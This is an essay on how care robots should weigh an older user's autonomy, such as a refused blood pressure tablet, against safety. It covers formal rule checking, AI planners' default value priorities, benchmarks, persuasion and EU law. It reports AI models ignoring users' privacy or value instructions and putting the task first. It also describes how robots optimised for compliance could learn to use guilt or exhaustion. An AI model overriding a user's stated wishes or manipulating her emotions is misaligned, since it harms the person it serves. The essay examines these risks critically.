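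Silva Junior and colleagues borrow a distinction between "hard" ethics, which covers non-negotiable constraints such as safety and certification, and "soft" ethics, which covers values that people may trade off depending on context. The paper lists autonomy, privacy and fairness as soft values.

If this classification means that safety can never give way but autonomy can, the patient's choice is overridden whenever somebody describes the issue as one of safety, regardless of the details of the case. Draper and Sorell's ordering, by contrast, normally puts autonomy first. There are good reasons to treat some safety requirements as fixed, such as the requirement that the sensors must not burn the patient's skin, because they protect her from the device. Compulsory monitoring is different because it protects her from her own decision.

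The researchers tested their method on a related conflict, in which the patient restricts her consent while the system is tracking her outdoors. Two specialists in system requirements and the system's engineer met to resolve it. The engineer said the sensors could not be switched off without compromising the system, so they agreed to keep the sensors running, make the data anonymous and change how the system transmits the data. They also deleted the requirement that had restricted outdoor tracking.

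The patient asked for less monitoring, but the solution was to keep monitoring her, only more discreetly. Anonymous data may protect her if a stranger gets hold of them, but she hadn't asked for that. The obstacle also came from this particular design, since engineers can build sensors with an off switch. No patient took part in the meeting. If one had, the engineer would at least have had to explain to her why her refusal didn't stop the sensors.

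### Vague words and numerical scores

Rules that depend on whether a user is "undressed" or "highly distressed" leave the robot to decide what those words mean. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) rewrite the curtain rule as a sequence of "if", "else if" and "else", which removes the ambiguity of "unless". They then use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

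The user sets how much each kind of garment counts towards being dressed. In the paper's example, a top counts 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and socks 0.1, and she sets the threshold at 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed. Extra pairs of socks add nothing. Letting the user set these values is attractive because two women who disagree about whether a nightgown is decent can each have a robot that follows her own standard.

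Distress is less straightforward. The system uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and a set of rules that link combinations of these to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. It then takes a weighted average:

distress = sum of (level given by each rule × how well that rule fits) / sum of (how well each rule fits)

When the user's score is above 0.6, the robot opens the curtains even if she is undressed. If the medium rules fit her with a total weight of 0.7 and the high rules with 0.3, her score is 0.59 and the curtains stay closed. If the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4, her score is 0.62 and the robot opens them. So the system still has a sharp cut-off, which the designers set, not the user.

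The score may also measure the wrong thing. High blood pressure raises the distress score, so the woman with the tablet could seem more distressed than she is, particularly on evenings when she hasn't taken it. Some blood pressure drugs slow the heart, which could make a frightened person seem calm. Asking her how she feels would often be more informative.

### A rule for the refused tablet

Townsend and colleagues mention a user who refuses medicine as an example of autonomy conflicting with the prevention of harm, but they don't write a rule for her. One possible rule for the blood pressure tablet is:

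- When the woman refuses her tablet, offer to remind her later,
- unless she says that her answer is final, in which case accept it and don't ask again that evening,
- unless she has also refused on the six previous evenings and has agreed that her nurse may know, in which case accept it and tell the nurse within a day.

Under these exceptions, the robot treats "not now" differently from "no" and reports a pattern of refusals only if she agrees. The seven-evening period is arbitrary, and she and her nurse could reasonably choose a longer one.

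The outcome also depends on how the software interprets "unless". Suppose on the seventh evening she says "not now" and means to take the tablet after the news. If the software follows the last exception that applies, the robot may message the nurse straight away. If the earlier exception must apply as well, the robot waits until her answer is final, which is presumably what she thought she was agreeing to.

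She might also want a rule that the robot must never tell her daughter. The language expresses a ban as "not within" a certain time, like the four minutes in ALMI's fall rule, so a permanent ban needs a very long limit. If a designer writes "not within 24 hours" of a refusal, the rule works as long as she refuses every evening, because each refusal renews the ban. Once she has taken the tablet two evenings in a row, the ban has lapsed and the robot can tell her daughter about the previous week's refusals.

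Suppose the clinic adds a rule that the robot must tell the nurse within 24 hours of a seventh refusal in a row, whether or not the woman agrees. Her own rule is that the robot must not tell the nurse for 48 hours after any refusal. These two rules conflict in the same way as the fire rule and the fall rule, with s = 0, d = 24 and p = 48, and the software would detect the conflict at once. A designer could fix it as Calinescu and colleagues fixed ALMI's rules, by shortening the ban, for example to 12 hours. The checker would then find no conflict, and the robot would tell the nurse between 12 and 24 hours after the seventh refusal.

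### What people still have to decide

Rules can be consistent and still thoroughly unfair to the user. The software can detect that the clinic's rule and the woman's rule conflict, but it can't determine which one should change. Deleting the clinic's rule would remove the conflict just as well as shortening her ban.

Townsend and colleagues would leave that choice to the group that writes the rules, and they argue that open consultation makes the result legitimate. As with surveys, this is plausible for the fire rule, which affects everyone in the building, but much less so for her tablet. If a nurse, a lawyer and an engineer outvote her on whether the robot reports her refusals, the fact that she took part does little to make the decision legitimate.

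The checks are still worth having because they let people find the conflict months before it would arise in her home and ask her what she wants. Without them, the robot would follow whichever rule its program happened to run first.

Unforeseen cases are harder to deal with. Townsend and colleagues accept that no group can be sure it has found every defeater, and suggest stopping when further discussion no longer improves the rule. The tablet rule above fails if the woman says no because she has already taken the tablet. The robot would offer to remind her later, and she might then take a second dose. Defeaters could be added for this and for evenings when she has been sick, but each addition makes the rule longer and harder for her to understand, and some situation will always be missing. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that where the rules have a gap, the robot may behave unacceptably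 with nothing to correct it. A reasonable fallback would be for the robot to ask her what is going on and do nothing drastic until she answers.

Designers also write most of these rules for a type of person, before they know the individual user. Calinescu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that an individual's preferences may remain unknown until the robot is in use. De Sanctis and colleagues' program provides part of the technical answer because it can load new rules without stopping the robot. In their design, though, experts revise the rules and an administrator manages the settings, so a user who no longer wanted her nurse informed would have to ask one of them to make the change.

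The user could have a larger part in setting the rules. In the agreement she makes before the robot arrives, she could fill in how many reminders she gets, how many times she can refuse before the robot tells someone, and whom it tells. She could change her answers later by telling the robot, but limits such as the ban on restraint would stay fixed. The software would check each new version for conflicts, which may be how it helps her most. If she had asked the robot to tell nobody about her tablets and also to send her nurse a full health report every month, the software could show her the conflict and let her choose.

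## Value priorities in robots run by AI models

Written rules never cover every situation. In the situations they miss, the behaviour of a robot run by an AI model depends on the model's default priorities, meaning the values that take precedence when no instruction ranks them. Those priorities come from training on many people's words, pictures and ratings, and nobody chose them for the individual user.

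### How a model plans for a robot

Some robots now use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, as their planner. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind does this. One model observes the room, talks to people, works out the steps of a task and tracks progress. A second model turns each step into movement.

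In the tablet case, the planner would receive a camera image of the woman, her spoken "no" and any standing instructions. It would then write the next step, perhaps "put the tablet away" or "message the nurse". A SLEEC rule could block the message. Without one, the robot's program contains no explicit weighting of her privacy against her health.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and was trained on the same data plus extra material on physical tasks. Google DeepMind also tells customers not to use the planner for safety-critical work such as healthcare. That probably rules out using it in a robot that hands out medicine, but other makers may set looser terms.

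### Where default priorities come from

Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text, which includes many people's views on what to do when an old woman refuses to take her medicine. Often, people then compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

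In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the ratings do not fully determine which values the model ends up with. They had ten reward models, built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families of open models, score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The Llama group generally ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma group did, while the Gemma group ranked words about relationships higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

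Scoring single words is very different from planning an evening's care, so a robot built on Llama would not necessarily respect a user's refusal to take a tablet. But a manufacturer that chooses a base model for its price or speed may also be choosing the robot's priorities without examining them.

### RobotValues: 8,707 household scenes

Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested such priorities in household situations. Their dataset, RobotValues, contains 8,707 artificial scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions. They built it in four steps:

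1. They took a real respondent's details from the World Values Survey, which covered 64 countries, and added a room and a time of day. A language model then wrote a scene in which a robot had to make a decision.
2. A language model proposed 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value. Some of the values, including autonomy and privacy, came from Abbo and colleagues, and the rest from the survey of household robot norms in the United States and China.
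3. A language model wrote how each person in the scene would react to each action. It then used these reactions to label the action with the value it put first.
4. An image model drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint. Software and one of the researchers removed faulty scenes, which left 8,707 of the original 16,000.

In one scene, a robot is clearing out items from a storage area for donation or disposal when the woman beside it stops to look through a box of mementos. The robot could carry on, wait or ask her what she wants to keep.

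For the main tests, Han and colleagues sorted the labels into ten norms: safety, consideration for feelings, privacy, security of sensitive information, efficiency, obeying social rules, following the owner's commands, accommodating people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner. The list omits autonomy, although they had used it to help generate the actions. The nearest norm concerns the robot's owner, who may be the user's daughter or insurer rather than the user. RobotValues therefore can't directly measure how often a model puts the user's autonomy first.

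Ten vision-language models used in robotics chose the most appropriate action in each scene, five times over, with the actions in a different order each time. Han and colleagues ranked the norms with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each norm i a weight w so that

probability that norm i beats norm j = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Suppose a robot can message the nurse (safety), explain the risk of a stroke (safety), offer a later reminder (accommodation) or keep the refusal private (privacy). If the model picks the message, safety gets one win over accommodation and one over privacy. The other safety action doesn't count. After thousands of choices, software finds the weights that best fit the wins and losses. If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, the model would favour safety in 75% of contests between them.

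Safety and accommodation scored consistently high, while privacy and information security scored low in several models. These scores may understate how much the models favour privacy, because the generator had to propose a privacy action even in a scene about a wet floor, where another action may have been more sensible. The high score for accommodation is mildly good news for the woman, since a robot that fits in with people's routines might readily accept "not now".

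### Telling a model which value to favour

Han and colleagues then told each model which norm to prioritise. An answer was correct if the chosen action carried that norm's label.

| Requested value | Correct choices, range across ten models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default choice | 65–80% | About 35% |
| Different from the default choice | 13–25% | About 20% |

The results in the first row are weak evidence of obedience, because the models would mostly have chosen those actions anyway. In the second row, the models did about as badly as if they had picked actions at random, and six of the ten did worse than chance. The instruction still had some effect, since a model that ignored it would usually have repeated its default choice and been wrong.

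One possible explanation is that the models didn't know which action served which value, so Han and colleagues asked them to name the value behind each action. Even when a model named it correctly, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16–29% of the time. When the researchers replaced the broad norm with the detailed value written for that scene, all ten models improved, but the best reached only 31%.

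Further training worked much better. Han and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-VL-2B on 70% of the scenes, each time giving it a norm to favour and the correct action. On scenes not used in training, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. A small model can therefore learn to follow such instructions, but these scenes came from the same generators as the training scenes and had the same kind of labels, so the model may partly have learned how this dataset assigns labels. On a separate test of matching written responses to values, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%.

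The models were small and open, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Han and colleagues left out general-purpose commercial models and dropped a Gemini planner for robots because testing it was too expensive and slow. Software wrote the scenes, the reactions and the labels. Two of the researchers checked about 100 samples at each of four stages, but no older person judged whether an action labelled "privacy" would protect their privacy. The models only picked from a list, so the study doesn't show what a physical robot would have done.

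### If the user puts privacy first

Suppose the woman tells her robot to put privacy first. RobotValues gives her good reason not to rely on that instruction if a small, untrained model plans the robot's actions and messages the nurse by default. It doesn't show that the robot would message the nurse on four evenings out of five, because the failure rate comes from many different scenes and a specific instruction such as "don't tell anyone I refused my tablet" is much clearer than "prioritise privacy".

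Stronger models are easier to steer, at least in their written answers. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 1,440 questions in which two values conflict. One was about mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. They told each model to play someone who favoured a value, then someone who opposed it, and compared both answers with a neutral one. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest in the first role and lowest in the second. Direct instructions to favour a value also shifted the answers. But when the models had to make a binding choice under time pressure, their answers moved towards security and achieving goals. A robot that has to decide quickly whether a user's refusal is an emergency faces a similar choice.

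Arguing for privacy is also easier than protecting it while completing a task. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, tested models on this in a simulator. In one scene, a model watches a person hide something and hears that she doesn't want the children to see her pill bottles. Someone unaware of this then tells the robot to move everything on the desk to a public cabinet. The model has to select the two actions that help without touching the hidden item and reject a third that exposes it.

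Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, selecting exactly the right actions in 51% of cases. No other model scored above 30%, and guessing would have scored 14%. Many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes were harmless because it left out an action it could safely have taken. Only about 7% of the actions it selected exposed the private item. Other models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, selected all three actions more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to carry out the full command when given time to reason.

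The user in these scenes had not spoken to the robot directly, so the models had to infer her wish. Models do not always follow explicit requests, though these ought to be easier to follow. In an earlier test of older models with written scenes, *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) found that models given both a task and a privacy request put the task first in up to 86% of cases.

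Even a very high success rate may be too low for keeping a secret. If a robot kept the woman's refusal private on 99% of evenings, and each evening were independent, the chance that it told no one in 100 evenings would be 0.99^100, or 37%. But a model may repeat the same choice in similar situations, so her secret could be much safer or could be revealed on the first evening. She can't take the information back, so software outside the model should block the message.

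Other people may also be instructing the robot. Companies usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user says. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that these prompts reflect their creators' values, that users often can't see them and that companies can change them instantly. If the maker instructs the robot in its system prompt to report missed medicines and the woman asks for privacy, the model receives conflicting instructions, and she may not know about the maker's.

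### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that a developer puts at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write such rules for robots at Google DeepMind. A model suggested a dangerous change to an ordinary photograph of a home or office, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edited the photograph to show it. The model then wrote instructions a robot might receive in that scene and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Software merged the rules, dropping any that repeated or contradicted earlier ones.

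A model refines a rule by inventing a situation in which following it would go wrong, then amending the rule to cover that case, much as people add defeaters to a SLEEC rule. For one constitution, agreement with human judgements about which instructions were undesirable rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after this refinement. The highest agreement was 84.3%, better than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

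One of the generated constitutions has 18 rules. They require the robot to respect people's privacy and get their consent before acting, but also to pass concerns on to "the appropriate personnel". If the woman refuses her tablet, these rules conflict. The first rule is to always prioritise people's safety and well-being, so a model that gave earlier rules priority would probably message her nurse. Rules derived from pictures of chainsaws and unattended stoves will favour safety, but they provide little guidance on a competent person's refusal.

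Sermanet and colleagues want people to review a robot's constitution and adapt its rules to each setting, so the woman could add, "Tell nobody that I have refused medicine unless I agree." She could check that the rule was there, which she can't do with priorities hidden inside a model. Whether the robot followed the rule would still depend on how well the model could act on written instructions. The researchers also sketched, but did not build, a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body.

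The newer tests in this series mainly concern physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) draws on hospital injury reports and the physical limits of robots. The test introduced with Gemini Robotics 2 checks, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. A robot could do well on both tests even if it reported every pill its user refused.

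### Learning one user's values

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI models that can serve people with different values. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes the main obstacle, which is that developers train models so thoroughly to be one kind of helpful assistant that the models often keep behaving that way when a user wants something else.

A user's values also vary in strength. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests whether a model can adjust how strongly it expresses a value, using four settings from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". It also tests giving the model short texts as a guide to a user's outlook. Either approach would suit the woman better than a simple ranking, because she may care a lot about keeping her refusals from her daughter but only slightly about keeping them from her nurse.

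Robots can also learn from examples at home. *EgoAsk* (2026) discusses methods that use a few examples to infer where a person likes things kept, and others that use ownership to limit what a robot may do with someone's belongings. The woman might show the robot that her tablet box goes in a drawer before visitors arrive. But the robot could easily make the wrong inference, such as that she likes a tidy table, or give her few examples too little weight compared with other users' data. Telling the robot why the box goes in the drawer would be quicker.

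### Turning her priorities into a number

The most promising method comes from research on medical emergencies. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) started from a finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had sent only about half of patients with clear emergencies to hospital. They argue that this kind of failure can come from misjudging how likely an emergency is, or from giving too much weight to avoiding unnecessary hospital visits. The models they tested were good at identifying which patients were more likely to need emergency care, so much of the problem probably lay in the priorities.

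Their method separates the two questions, and a designer could adapt it to the case of the refused tablet. For example, the woman might want her refusals kept private but agree that the robot may message her nurse if she seems to be refusing because she is ill.

1. **She states the trade-off.** The robot asks how many needless messages she would accept to avoid missing one illness. She says four.
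2. **The designer turns her answer into a threshold.** Let p be the probability that she is ill. Staying silent has an expected cost of 4 × p, and sending a message has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). The message is worthwhile if 4p > 1 − p, which means p must be above 20%.
3. **The model estimates the probability.** On an ordinary evening it might say 2%. If she is pale and says the room is spinning, it might say 40%.
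4. **The model decides.** In a separate query, it receives her ratio of four to one and chooses whether to send the message.
5. **The designer checks the decisions against the estimates.** This requires a few hundred written examples of evenings, which the designer can run through the model before the robot enters her home.

If R is the number of needless messages she would accept, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R). The designer can also calculate R from the threshold the model seems to use.

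| Needless messages accepted per missed illness (R) | Message the nurse if the probability of illness is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

If the model sends a message whenever its own estimate passes 5%, it is behaving as if the user had said 19 instead of four. If it sends one whenever the estimate passes 1%, it will message the nurse even on an ordinary evening, when the estimate is 2%. Either result would reveal the default priority before the user lost any privacy.

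Yamin and colleagues tried the method on 1,248 versions of written medical cases. When they gave no ratio, the models' priorities varied widely, from moderately to strongly favouring safety. When they stated one, GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 shifted its priorities in the requested direction, but by less than they had asked. With reasoning switched off, the priorities of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed, which fits Han and colleagues' results for small models.

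If a model doesn't follow the woman's ratio, the designer can have it estimate only the probability of illness and use ordinary code to compare that estimate with her 20% threshold. The model's default priorities then can't change the threshold, but the robot would still send too many messages if the model overestimated the probability. To check for this, the designer would need to compare the model's estimates with what happened to people like her, and such records may be scarce.

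She may also find it hard to give a number. The robot could instead describe several evenings, ask on which ones she would want the nurse to know, and work out her ratio from the answers. If she says "none of them", the robot has nothing to weigh, and the code should block the message.

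## Asking again, persuading, reporting and refusing

Most of the proposed methods lead the robot to do something between obeying the user and overriding her. The table lists the robot's main options when the user is competent to decide, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What it costs the user | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | A little peace and quiet, and much more if it happens every night | She may have been busy, or she asked for a second reminder |
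| Inform | Very little, unless she has said she doesn't want to know | She lacks a fact that could change her mind |
| Persuade | She has to defend her decision in her own home | The robot is appealing to a goal she still has, and she can end the conversation |
| Record | Some privacy, even if nobody looks | She has agreed to the record and has a use for it |
| Tell a relative or clinician | Control over who knows about her health | Her consent, serious danger to others, or an emergency in which she can't answer |
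| Decline to help | Whatever she asked for, if she can't get it another way | Danger to others, or a limit she accepted beforehand |
| Prevent | The choice itself | Danger to others, or a hazard she hasn't noticed |

The order from least to most intrusive is only approximate. Asking the user a ninth time in one evening intrudes more than sending a single message to a nurse she has chosen. The robot should not move down the list until the user gives in, because each response needs its own justification.

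Many of the nurses and carers whom Kim and colleagues consulted wanted a robot to offer a refused tablet at least three times, then record the refusal and notify someone. Their robot, Dori, therefore stops after three prompts and automatically sends a record to the user's family and medical staff. It does this whether the user is distracted or, like Mr K, is avoiding a tablet that makes him sleepy. Mr K's doctor might change the prescription if told about the sleepiness, but a record of missed tablets wouldn't include that reason. If a user gave up a daily tablet for good, three prompts a day would total 1,095 a year.

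### Informing, persuading, nudging and manipulating

Informing the woman means giving her the relevant facts, including those that favour refusing. The robot could tell her how many strokes the tablet prevents and how many people it makes dizzy. Persuading means openly giving her reasons for one choice, for example by reminding her that in March she said she was determined to avoid a stroke.

Nudging means changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and about equally easy. For example, the robot might put a user's pill beside her evening tea, which helps if she wants to take it but tends to forget. If she has already refused the pill, leaving it there is a silent way of asking her again.

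*Should my robot know what's best for me?* (Fronemann, Pollmann and Loh, 2021) defines manipulation as influencing someone with misinformation or psychological effects, such as guilt and peer pressure, rather than with reasons. Coercion relies on threats, such as keeping the woman's book from her until she swallows the tablet.

Fronemann and colleagues imagine a robot called NIKA, which lives with an 82-year-old widower and encourages him to do a daily quiz to keep his mind active. When he declines, NIKA gives him logical arguments for playing and acts sad. They judge both tactics by how much pressure the robot applies and how closely its aim matches preferences he has stated. They accept the arguments, provided he has said he wants to train his brain, because arguments are fairly mild and he can see what the robot is doing. They reject the show of sadness even if the aim is his own, because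 it may affect him strongly and he can't recognise it as a technique. If he doesn't share the aim, they think a robot shouldn't manipulate or coerce him at all.

Their approach depends on the robot knowing whether a stated preference still holds. A man who declines a quiz may still want to train his brain but not feel like it today, or he may have decided that quizzes are a waste of time. The robot could ask him which it is, as it could ask the woman whether she is refusing her tablet for tonight or for good.

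### Learning what works on similar people

After each attempt, NIKA records the time, the man's mood and activity, the strategy it used and whether he played. It then creates new rules for approaching him. A company could combine such records from thousands of homes to find out what works on each type of user.

In an invented example, half the users who refuse a tablet change their minds 30% of the time if the robot explains the risk, but only 10% of the time if it mentions their children. For the other half, the rates are 10% and 50%. A robot that treats everyone alike can change users' minds at most 30% of the time, by always mentioning their children. A robot that can tell the two groups apart can raise this to 40%.

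The woman would hear only a natural-sounding remark about her daughter. She could not know that the robot chose it because widows who live near their daughters tend to give in to it, or that the robot talks to other users about strokes. She might recognise a salesman's patter after hearing him use it on somebody else, but she never hears the robot talk to its other users.

An acceptance looks the same in the data whether the woman learned something or felt guilty. Software optimized for more acceptances will therefore use guilt wherever it works better than information, even if nobody intends this.

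Timing raises a similar problem. NIKA learns that the widower isn't a morning person and suggests the quiz in the afternoon, which is considerate. But a robot could also learn from the same data that a user argues least when she is exhausted, and start asking her then.

One useful test is whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it honestly. The woman probably wouldn't mind hearing that the robot waits until after the news because she dislikes interruptions, but she would mind hearing that it waits until she is too tired to argue. The test is incomplete because she may know that a robot's sad face is an act and still feel bad. Designers could therefore let the robot learn convenient times and clear wording, but not which emotions make her give in. Fronemann and colleagues also want the robot to tell users what data it has used, what it has concluded and how they can change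 this.

Researchers are already studying which persuasive strategies work. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) reviews strategies for changing people's behaviour and methods of evaluating them. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) compares strategies focused on the relationship with strategies focused on the person the robot is trying to influence. These experiments need to measure more than compliance, since people may comply because they have been worn down rather than convinced. Researchers could also ask participants whether they noticed the technique and whether they would let the robot use it again, and check what participants do once the robot stops.

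Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, report that paid carers tended to oppose forcing older people to comply because it was bound to fail. They point out that this may imply that force would be justified if it worked. A robot that reliably persuaded older people to comply would also remove those carers' main objection.

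### Not fetching a drink and taking it away

Emma, the 68-year-old alcoholic in the Open Roboethics survey, can't fetch things for herself. Her robot withholds its own help if it won't bring her a whisky, but it interferes with something she has if it pours away a glass already on her table.

Medical ethics has a similar distinction. Draper and colleagues note that patients may refuse any treatment but can choose only among those their doctor is willing to provide. Focus group participants who were torn over Louis's online poker reasoned the same way. They thought a robot acting as a health worker could block the gambling site, but they accepted that he might find another way to gamble. A robot that blocks the site on its own screen is declining to help, whereas one that blocks it on every device in his home is preventing him from using it there.

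Louis could presumably use a laptop instead, whereas Emma may have no other way to get a drink. How much a refusal harms her depends partly on what she could do before the robot arrived. Suppose a home help used to pour her a whisky every evening, and the council then replaced the home help with a robot that won't. The robot takes nothing from her table, but she has lost a drink she used to get. If nobody had ever brought her drinks, the refusal would leave her no worse off than before, though still worse off than a neighbour who can walk to the cupboard.

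A patient whose doctor declines to provide a treatment can often ask another doctor, but Emma has only one robot. It should therefore refuse openly instead of pretending it can't find the bottle, and it should help her phone a friend who may decide differently. Refusing to make the call as well would go beyond declining to take part, because it would make it harder for her to ask someone else.

Withholding the woman's book is harder to defend than withholding Emma's whisky. Bringing the whisky would contribute to the harm the robot is trying to avoid, but bringing the book harms nobody. The robot withholds the book purely as a punishment, so withholding it is coercion even though the robot only stays still.

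Emma might also ask the robot in the morning to refuse her whisky in the evening. Refusing would then carry out her own plan. But she may change her mind for good reasons, so the robot could wait an hour before applying any change to the plan. That would give some weight to her morning decision without making it permanent. If she is already drunk when she changes her mind, her capacity to decide may be in doubt.

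### Telling somebody else

A robot can accept a refusal and still report it, so it needs a separate rule about who finds out. Older people in the focus groups mostly accepted health professionals seeing the robot's records but were more divided about relatives. One Dutch participant saw no reason to tell Louis's daughters-in-law once his doctor knew. Paid carers also tended to think that relatives shouldn't have access.

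Fronemann and colleagues use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that suit the setting. For example, a man's doctor may know his medical history but not his holiday plans, while the reverse is true of his boss. A single question about "sharing health data" is therefore too broad, because the woman may want her nurse to hear about dizziness but not about every missed dose.

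People can also consent in advance without understanding what they are accepting. NIKA's user accepts the terms in the manual by switching the robot on. Fronemann and colleagues think this may satisfy the law, but it isn't meaningful consent if he doesn't understand the terms. They suggest explaining data use in small pieces when it becomes relevant, and later reminding users of their choices and asking again. The woman's robot could show her its first message to the nurse before sending it. She would learn more about what she had agreed to by reading "refused on seven evenings in a row" than from a form she signed in January.

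A threshold can reduce needless reports. Suppose the robot sends a report when a user has refused on k evenings in a row, and that she refuses on any evening with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of reports a year is roughly

365 × (1 − p) × p^k

The factor (1 − p) is included because each run of refusals begins after an evening when she took the tablet. If she skips the tablet on 30% of evenings, perhaps because she often eats out, a threshold of three produces about seven reports a year, while a threshold of seven produces about one every 18 years. Real refusals tend to cluster, for example during a holiday, so reports would be more frequent than these figures suggest.

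The longer threshold also delays the report by four days if she stops taking her blood pressure tablet altogether, but that delay matters far less than it would with insulin.

False alarms can damage trust on both sides. If a nurse looks after 40 users and each generates seven needless reports a year, she receives 280 and may only skim an important one. Users may hide what they do to avoid being reported. If the woman flushes her tablet down the toilet to avoid a phone call, the robot may record that she took it. Her doctor would then see high blood pressure despite an apparently perfect record and might prescribe a stronger dose, which could put her at more risk than if she had openly refused the tablet.

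### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

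1. Someone markets the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A robot that made the woman feel guilty until she took her tablet could meet the first three conditions and still fall outside the ban, because a prescribed tablet usually does more good than harm. The case would be different if the robot kept pressing her to take a tablet that made her faint. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The guidelines also count psychological harm, which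 can build up over time, so months of nightly guilt might qualify.

According to the law firm Wiggin, the ban on exploiting vulnerability is similarly limited to practices likely to cause serious harm, such as personalised scams aimed at older people. Both bans therefore protect users much better against fraud than against well-meant manipulation, which a care robot is more likely to use.

Some features of the ban on manipulation suit care robots. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, so a maker isn't excused merely because the robot learned from its own data that making people feel guilty works. It also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but if the manipulation is personalised, they may consider its effect on one user. A daughter who uses the robot only privately doesn't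 have a professional user's duties under the Act, but the robot's maker still has to comply.

Ordinary persuasion remains legal. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a system is likely to be legal if it works transparently, supports free and informed consent and follows other relevant rules. The guidelines aren't binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

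*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 without removing these bans. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. It postponed the requirements for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date.

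Emotion recognition counts as high-risk even in a system meant for private use at home. A robot that reads a user's mood from her face or voice to choose its approach would therefore probably have to meet the stricter requirements, but not for another year. Under the amended Act, AI meant only for assistance or convenience doesn't perform a safety function, so a simple reminder is unlikely to count as high-risk on safety grounds, but a fall alarm might.

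### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. As adopted in 2016, it gives health data special protection, and a record of refused tablets is health data. To process such data, a company usually needs either the person's explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time, or another legal ground.

The GDPR also allows health professionals bound by confidentiality to process the data they need to provide care. It allows data processing that protects someone's vital interests if she is physically or legally unable to consent. The vital-interests ground would cover a robot that finds the woman unconscious and sends her medical details to an ambulance crew, but not one that reports that she has just refused a tablet. The robot's provider would normally need her explicit consent to tell her daughter about the refusal. It might be able to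 tell her nurse without consent, as part of her care, so the GDPR may give her less control over that message than an ethical rule requiring the robot to ask first would.

The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A second reminder is too minor for these limits to apply. They would apply if an insurer's software ended the woman's cover because she missed tablets, and might apply if software withdrew a robot she depends on. If such a decision relies on health data, the insurer needs suitable safeguards and either her explicit consent or a law that allows this for reasons of substantial public interest.

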